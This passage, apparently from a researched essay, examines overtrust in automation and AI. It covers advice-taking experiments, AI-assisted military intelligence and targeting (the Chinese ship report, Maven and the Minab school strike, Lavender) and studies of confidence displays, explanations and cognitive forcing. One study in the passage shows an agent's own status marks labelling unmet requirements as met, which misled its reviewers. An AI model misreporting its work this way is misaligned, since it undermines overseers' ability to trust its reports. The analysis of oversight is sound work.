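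A much larger experiment tested whether experience with AI makes a difference. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could not see every feature clearly. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

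The people least familiar with AI changed their answer after AI advice in an estimated 19 per cent of cases. The rate was 29 per cent among people with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent among the most familiar. It varied less with factual knowledge of AI (22, 25 and 16 per cent, from least to most) and with experience of using it (20, 25 and 18), but again peaked in the middle group. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

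That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows how willing people were to take advice, not how often they took bad advice. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse, on average, by following advice that is right half the time.

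The participants were not trained operators either. Horowitz and Kahn argued that this didn't matter much, because fairly low-ranking personnel would do such a task and there was no reason to expect them to behave differently from the public. A follow-up with future officers suggests that they do behave differently.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey participants in 9.0 per cent. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for AI background, practice scores and other factors.

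The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' larger difference is a sign of better resolution, although the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate in this experiment.

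West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, which may explain the result. But the cadets were also better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52. Adjusting for practice scores should remove part of this advantage, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

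The study's other main finding is doubtful. It reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that people make this error far more often than they accept wrong advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include nearly all of them. If so, it counts people as rejecting correct advice when they had already given the right answer and the AI agreed with them. Schemmer and colleagues leave out such cases for this reason.

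Cadets are not yet officers, and few recent experiments have tested serving personnel. An exception, by Ranes and colleagues, studied 17 military aviators but did not test whether they resisted wrong advice. A 12-minute survey also leaves out most of what makes a Patriot crew's job hard. The general who asked Hawley to investigate the shootdowns described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

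## AI in military intelligence and targeting

A Patriot crew had about a minute to question what its screen showed. Intelligence analysts and the planners who choose targets usually have hours or days, but they have also passed on wrong answers from machines. Two such cases from the 2026 war between the United States and Iran have become public. Almost all the evidence comes from anonymous officials talking to journalists, so it is weaker than the evidence on the *Royal Majesty* or the Tornado, where official investigators published findings.

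To show that overtrust caused these outcomes, an investigator would need to establish what the system could do, what its users believed it could do, and whether contradictory information was available to them. The investigator would also need to consider whether haste, orders or bad data would have led to the same outcome even if the users' trust had exactly matched the system's capability.

### The Chinese ship

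In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely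 at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

One of CNN's four sources said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

The chatbot's accuracy at identifying cargo is not publicly known. But even a very accurate system can be wrong most of the times it reports nuclear components, because such cargo is so rare. The intercepts may have made this ship more suspicious than most, which would make the report more likely to be correct. An analyst who understood the system would still have wanted to check.

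The evidence doesn't show what the analyst believed, so Keating goes too far in calling the episode a textbook case of automation bias. An analyst who forwards a chatbot's answer may think it is right, be in a hurry, or assume that somebody else will check it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that there have always been bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

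The people who received the report, by contrast, may not have known that AI was involved. In Lee and See's terms, their trust probably rested on process. A standard report normally means that a trained person has gathered and weighed sources, and readers who had found such reports reliable had some reason to believe this one. The AI had reproduced the format, possibly without anyone having gathered or weighed sources. Fluent prose can mislead people in a similar way, but a military format is probably more persuasive because it has an institution's backing.

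The case therefore does not fit the definition of overtrust neatly. The readers trusted the report more than the chatbot's capability justified, but they may have thought they were trusting a colleague. Teaching them about the limits of chatbots would not have helped unless they also knew which reports to be careful with.

Checking the report against the original intelligence exposed the mistake. Another reader could have gone through the finished report many times without finding it, because a false statement about cargo can be consistent with the rest of the page. Wide circulation may even have made things worse, if each reader took it as a sign that others had approved the report.

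Keating notes that it is unclear from CNN's account how the error was discovered. Perhaps the prospect of boarding a Chinese ship made someone nervous enough to check. If so, a false report with less dramatic consequences might never get the same scrutiny. Haste is a weak excuse here, because a cargo ship is slow and a few hours' delay for checking would probably have done little harm. However, the analyst may not have broken any clear rule. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

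### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one of them was American, and that the US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The US government had not directly accepted blame. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had said only that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026).

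Counts of the dead differ. Shalev cites the local prosecutor's figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Earlier figures were higher. Femena's *The children of Minab Report* (2026) gave 168 victims in April, including 110 students, and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) put the total at over 170.

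The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been inside the base. A wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The American target database still listed the site as a military facility.

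An analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Others later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

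Contradictory information was therefore available, though how easy it was to find depended on who was looking. A planner could not see the 2019 note without knowing about the other tool. But the school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an internet search could have found it. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019, several years after the wall went up, and should have shown it. The military might not have needed newer images if someone had compared these with older ones.

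### What Maven contributed

The main American targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, suggests possible targets, and helps personnel rank them and choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven identified objects in images correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather. These older figures are a good reason not to trust Maven's image recognition, but they may have little to do with Minab, where the military label apparently came from a database entry that people had written and then failed to correct. Even a system that identified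 objects perfectly could have repeated that label if nothing prompted it to check the images.

Journalists initially disagreed about how much to blame AI. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound in Minab was a fixed site that would have been on the list long before the war. Reports also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran within Maven. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did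 not play a decisive role in choosing the target.

In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account based on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the causes in that account as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

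The two accounts can be reconciled. People created the error and left it in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and other people did not catch it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, though he was not reporting the inquiry's findings.

The published accounts don't show whether planners said they had assumed that Maven checked its sources, or whether investigators inferred "too much confidence" from the lack of checking, so the phrase may not be direct evidence of overtrust. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

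A planner could plausibly count the same evidence twice. After seeing a site listed as military in the database and then recommended by Maven, the planner may think that two sources agree. But if the recommendation is based on the database entry, there is only one source, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s chart and electronic map both depended on the same GPS receiver.

Planners with an accurate opinion of Maven might have spared the school. They would have known that its recommendations were only as good as the records behind them, and that some of those records were very old. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years out of date. Planners who knew this would have had good reason to ask for *target vetting*, an optional step that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping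 vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anybody asked for it.

Checking the targets carefully would also have taken time and staff. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that a careful check of one site takes two hours, and that planners have 48 hours before the first strikes. Checking 1,000 sites takes 2,000 hours. An analyst who works twelve hours a day can do 24 hours of checking in that time, so the job needs 84 analysts. If software then produces a list ten times as long and the staff stays the same, each site gets about 12 minutes, which is too little for a careful check even if nobody trusts the software too much.

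Haste cannot be the whole explanation either, because the site had probably been on a list for years and several people had looked at it before the war. The United States has made a similar mistake without any such AI. In 1999 its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The American government said that planners had got the location of their intended target wrong and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China rejected this account.

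Overtrust in Maven was therefore at most one cause of the deaths in Minab and, on the public evidence, probably not the main one. Correcting the database entry would have removed the school from the list regardless of how much anyone trusted the software. Maven may have contributed mainly by letting planners act on so many old records at once. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders use such systems to generate as many targets as possible, and that the time left for operators to review them is "exceedingly small".

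### More AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating, citing Bloomberg, describes upgrades that Palantir designed to make Maven recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

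There is a good case for automating these checks. Comparing old and new pictures of thousands of buildings is tedious, and a tired person can easily miss a wall or playground. The military already had software that could compare satellite images in fine detail, but Albergotti explains that reviewers commonly sent a target for this analysis only if they had first noticed something odd. Running the software on every site would remove that dependence on a person's suspicion. Some targeting experts have also suggested automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and passing any conflict to a person. Either check might well have found the school.

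If the new checks work and people trust Maven as much as before, overtrust falls, because capability has moved closer to trust. But people may start to trust it more. Reviewers who used to read a recommendation as "the database lists this as military" may come to read it as "AI has checked this", and look less closely at sites without a warning. The automated check could miss a clinic that moved into an old barracks last month, or families sheltering in a real military building. Errors would then be fewer but harder to catch, like those of the benefits office's better machine.

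An AI can catch an outdated database entry by checking it against recent images or a public map, but a second program that reads only the same entry will repeat the error.

No public figures show how many outdated entries the new checks find or miss, so outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. This fits Lee and See's loop, because a strike on the wrong building looks like a success if the only feedback is that the missile hit the chosen coordinates. Trust in the targeting system then grows when it should fall. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, and so don't get them.

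The military expanded Maven's role without waiting for such results, making it a permanent programme in March, within weeks of the strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account, none of which any rule currently requires.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the main question is whether officers approved targets with little checking even though they knew quite well how often the AI was wrong. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an AI system called Lavender in the Israeli magazine *+972*, drawing on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

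According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army's Lavender system used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the data behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and contributing nothing except a stamp of approval.

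Confirming that a target is a man catches only one kind of mistake. It does not catch a police officer or a fighter's relative whose communication patterns resemble a fighter's, or a man who has taken over somebody else's phone. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked. Not everyone on the list was targeted in a strike, so this is not an estimate of deaths.

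The officers apparently knew the system's error rate, and their commanders had accepted it, so the officers' reported beliefs are not a simple case of overtrust. An officer who believes that a system is wrong one time in ten, and approves its targets anyway because that is the policy, is well calibrated, and being told that the machine makes mistakes would change nothing. One officer did say that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, but this comparison with a grieving human does not show that he overestimated the machine.

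The reported pressure to produce more targets seems to explain the short checks better than a lack of time does. At 20 seconds each, fifty approvals take about 17 minutes. Officers had other work, and confirming someone's identity takes far longer than a minute or two, but commanders could presumably have demanded more than 20 seconds for a decision to kill.

The 90 per cent figure might still have led to overtrust. Officers told Abraham that the army sometimes used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, and that the system then began to pick out civil defence workers and police. Checking a sample under a narrow definition does little to establish accuracy under a broader one. Anyone who still relied on the original figure after the change would have trusted the system too much, just as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* kept trusting a GPS receiver that had lost its signal.

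The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the system did and how carefully people checked it, and outsiders have no records to settle this. The officers' accounts are more believable because they reflect badly on the officers themselves, but six accounts are not enough to establish how common 20-second approvals were across an army. Keating repeats the reports of a "rubber stamp" and errors up to 10 per cent of the time, and suggests that overreliance on AI may have led to civilian deaths. Based on the officers' accounts, it would be at least as accurate to say that their commanders had decided how many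 errors to tolerate.

### Early Maven in Somalia and Syria

A single disaster cannot show whether AI makes targeting worse overall. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined this question in Somalia, where the US military introduced early Maven software in December 2017. The software then consisted mainly of programs for recognising people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians, and the article's full title says that its introduction "saw increased civilian harm".

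The first of these findings is easier to defend than a causal reading of the second. The military has not revealed which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can compare the years before and after its arrival, but not strikes with and without it. Other things changed at about the same time. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. Harm could have increased for that reason even if Maven had made each strike slightly safer. But if AI had greatly improved the protection of civilians, one might expect some sign of it, and those who promise such an improvement have the records that could demonstrate it.

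Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria that shows more clearly how a correct output can mislead. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and has not released the results of a later review.

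Maven appears to have worked as intended by detecting a vehicle. It could not determine why the men were there. If Barakat's account is true, somebody judged the vehicle to be a threat without enough evidence. This could be poor functional specificity, in which trust in the system's ability to find objects extends to a judgement the system did not make. It could equally be a commander's fear of an approaching vehicle during a dangerous raid, which would not require any opinion about AI. The case also shows that better detection can lead to harm that accuracy figures do not measure. If the software had missed the car, as the human observers did, the men would probably have got home.

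AI may still prevent mistakes. Albergotti argues that machines can take in far more information than the current human-led process, and compares automated targeting with self-driving cars, whose rare accidents get more attention than the greater number caused by people. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a car company can compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, whereas the US military has not published a comparable rate for strikes, with or without AI. Albergotti also concedes that automation increases the possible number of strikes. If a system halves the chance of hitting the wrong building but commanders use it to make three times as many strikes, they will still hit more wrong buildings.

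### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. American officials have explained that the word is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

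The phrase also doesn't require a person to control a weapon by hand or approve every shot. A person can exercise judgement earlier, for instance by deciding where and when a defensive system may fire and at what kinds of target. This makes sense for missiles that arrive faster than anyone can react. The directive also sets more specific requirements, including realistic testing and training in a system's capabilities and limits, both of which would have helped Patriot crews in 2003.

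However, the directive is about weapons. Maven only recommends targets, and a chatbot that reads cargo lists is even further removed from the use of force. In both cases a person decides what to do next, so a rule meant to stop weapons from acting without human judgement appears to add little. The Defense Department's separate principles for AI are more relevant. As Schuler summarises them, they require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement. The report on the Chinese ship did poorly on traceability because its format made AI work look like a conventional intelligence product.

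Even where a rule on human judgement applies, an organisation can satisfy it by having a suitably senior person approve the target. The rule doesn't specify how much time that person should have, what information they should be able to see, or how many wrong targets they should catch. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision about Minab, that person could have exercised judgement in good faith on a file that described a school as a naval facility.

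Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 gave a similar warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran Project Maven, sees a danger of "short-circuiting critical human review", but he told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

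Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western militaries cannot choose targets at machine speed and keep their present form of human oversight. He wants allied governments to redesign oversight and agree now which judgements should stay with people. British targeting doctrine suggests one way to divide them. A legal adviser asks whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser asks whether it is wise, for example, whether it might anger a country whose help the alliance will need later.

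Reserving the second question for people is reasonable because it has no agreed right answer. But the policy adviser still needs to know what is in the building. If that information comes from the same unchecked record as the recommendation, having a person make the final judgement will not correct errors in the record.

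## What brings trust back into line with capability

Reducing people's trust in a machine is easy, but it helps only where they trust the machine more than it deserves. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. The harbour's camera system, for example, should display how often it has identified vessels correctly, with separate figures for clear weather and fog. It should also show intermediate results, such as the outline it matched to a ship. The lookout should know what the system was designed to do and which conditions its makers did not consider.

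Lee and See call this guidance tentative, but some experiments they review support parts of it. When a display showed more reliable sources more brightly, people gave those sources more weight. Pilots who knew that an aid's predictions were sometimes wrong divided their attention sensibly between the predictions and the raw data.

Making a system more capable can make it harder to understand, so a simpler, less capable one may sometimes serve better. Suppose a sophisticated camera system names 900 of 1,000 vessels correctly, but the lookout can't tell which 100 are wrong. The lookout, who alone would get 75 per cent right, does best to follow the system every time. A simpler system gets only 850 right, but nearly all its mistakes involve ships partly hidden behind others. It names 790 of the 800 fully visible ships correctly and only 60 of the 200 hidden ones. A lookout who takes over for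 the hidden ships gets 150 of them right, bringing the total to 940.

The advantage disappears if the lookout never learns the pattern, because always following the cruder system gives only 850. Lee and See did not test the idea, and they left open to what extent better displays and training could make the choice unnecessary.

### Better judgement or just less trust

People who follow a machine less often will accept fewer of its wrong answers, but they may be no better at telling wrong answers from right ones. For example, a reviewer might accept 90 per cent of a machine's right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, then 70 and 60 per cent after a stern warning. If the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer now rejects another 20 wrong answers but also another 180 right ones, which is disuse. A remedy that lowered only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 60 per cent,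 would catch the same 20 errors without rejecting more right answers. A trial can detect this better discrimination only if it includes both right and wrong outputs.

Few trials of ways to calibrate trust resemble real work. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and online panels.

### Confidence displays and warnings

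A confidence display shows a person, case by case, when the machine is more likely to be wrong. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested one in 2006 with pilots in a flight simulator who were using an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those with the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response when the aid's advice was wrong, which is good evidence that they were better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

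But better calibrated trust doesn't always improve decisions. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI model without making their decisions more accurate. A low score can lead someone to doubt an answer, but to improve on it they still need knowledge that the model lacks.

With language models, designers also have to worry about whether the stated confidence is accurate. The wording of that confidence affects readers. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions using an AI search engine. When it expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that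 may have been due to chance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in photographs, first alone and then with advice. One version of the advice ended with a general warning to verify it. Another highlighted words the model had given a low probability. In the third, the model argued for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work it out. The table shows the results for the logic questions, excluding cases where the person's first answer already agreed with the advice.

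| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a general warning | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but people also seem to have taken less good advice, so much of the effect was lower trust overall. Highlighting is limited because it relies on word probability, which reflects how predictable the wording is, not whether the answer is true. The warning helped people both resist bad advice and take good advice, and it was the only version with a statistically significant improvement in how well they told the two apart. It takes little effort to add, and people spent about as long on the advice as they did without it.

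That result is weaker than it looks, because the warning did not significantly improve discrimination on the photographs, and none of the three versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Each person also answered only two questions of each kind, whereas a regular chatbot user sees the same warning every day. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers don't work, but its evidence is weak because it relied on 52 people's ratings of their own trust and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimers.

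### Explanations and sources

Explanations often just make an answer more persuasive, even though they give the reader something to check. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people obscure factual questions along with a language model's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, estimates how many final answers would be correct if people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time.

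| The model's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers correct with a 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 74% |

People who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But people who had sources accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers and opened a source in only about 28 per cent of cases.

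The last column complicates the usual case against explanations, because whether they help depends on the user's goal. People who only want right answers from a good model benefit from being persuaded, so an explanation helps them more than sources do. Agreeing every time would help them most, making them right 90 per cent of the time. But explanations hinder people whose job is to catch the model's errors. The share of wrong answers that people corrected fell from 22 to 17 per cent with an explanation and rose to 32 per cent with sources.

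People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half.

Explanations seem to help when checking them is easier than doing the task. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that, in difficult mazes, explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check. In easy mazes, they made little difference. Lumbroso draws a similar lesson from two other studies. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations led people to accept recommendations whether they were right or wrong, while Chen and colleagues (2023) found that comparable examples, which let readers reason for themselves, improved decisions.

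Showing people more of a model's workings can also make them worse at checking it. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see more were less able to detect and correct the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a related problem with an AI agent that looks things up on the web. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's results were correct. They used either the agent's full record or a clearer display, which listed the task's requirements, linked them to the evidence and marked each as met, contradicted or unknown. With the clearer display, they judged 37 of 48 results correctly, compared with 35 of 48 with the full record, and found errors in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their confidence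 averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the clearer display, compared with 3.6 with the full record.

The marks on the display came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met had a green tick beside it. Participants often justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the steps looked reasonable. The accuracy figures are very rough because there were only twelve participants, but a display like this probably helps people navigate the evidence more than it helps them doubt it.

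### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they get help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, the recommendation and an explanation appeared immediately. In the "cognitive forcing" designs, people had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the recommendation.

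When the AI's recommendation was wrong, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 27 per cent with the forcing designs. People without any AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong recommendations.

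Overall accuracy barely changed, at 56 per cent with the ordinary designs and 57 per cent with forcing. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Forcing therefore seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, but also led them to refuse more good advice. On these rough figures, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 79 per cent of the time.

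Having people decide before seeing the system's advice worked no better than making them wait for it or click to see it. The clearest gains were among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, which is discouraging if the aim is to protect less attentive people.

Later work has not settled whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they answer first. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, so they trusted it less without being better at telling when it was wrong. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the advice, and people who received plain advice still gave in to 56 per cent of the wrong advice on the logic questions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants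 record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing a language model's answer, but leaves open whether this will reduce harmful reliance or make people cling to a wrong first answer.

Even so, deciding first helps oversight in ways these figures don't measure. It makes a supervisor look at every case at least briefly, and it gives the employer a record of the supervisor's judgment before the machine could influence it.

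### Seeing the machine fail

Letting people see a machine fail seems to correct overtrust better than warning them that it can. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others only heard that it might. Those who had seen failures later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all they needed to. Some participants still followed wrong diagnoses.

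The increase in checking is promising. People who check a correct diagnosis will usually still accept it, so more checking should help them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones without making them underuse the machine. However, 24 people are too few to show how much errors fell. The main difficulty is preparing the training, because trainers have to know how the machine actually fails. This is hard with a language model, which may fail on one of four nearly identical questions.

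The kind of failure people practise on also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people wrote programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. They readily noticed faulty code when automatic checks failed, but often missed defects that passed the checks, while feeling quite confident. Trainees who have practised only on failures that trigger a warning may learn to rely on warnings. A regular AI user whom the researchers interviewed recalled that a citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but the researchers could not tell whether such alertness outlasts the immediate failure.

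### Ten minutes of manual control

Briefly taking over a task from automation can help people notice its later failures. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in the flight simulator that had produced the classic evidence of complacency. Participants supervised automated gauges through three 30-minute sessions while doing other tasks, and some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Afterwards they caught significantly more of the automation's failures, while participants who never took over continued to miss many. Taking over also helped when the researchers assigned it only to people who had been monitoring poorly, so employers might not need to require it of everyone.

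This probably improved discrimination, because the gauges showed the true readings and people only had to look at them. The drawback is that the operator has to work without the machine for ten minutes, which matters little in a simulator but more in a hospital where the machine finds tumours that doctors miss. Practising on old cases would avoid the risk to patients, but it may not work as well.

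*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends that people who supervise agents regularly do the underlying work unaided, or rotate between doing it with and without assistance. The paper bases this recommendation on earlier research and doesn't test it. A programmer may need far longer than ten minutes to regain an understanding of a large body of code that an agent has written.

### Accountability

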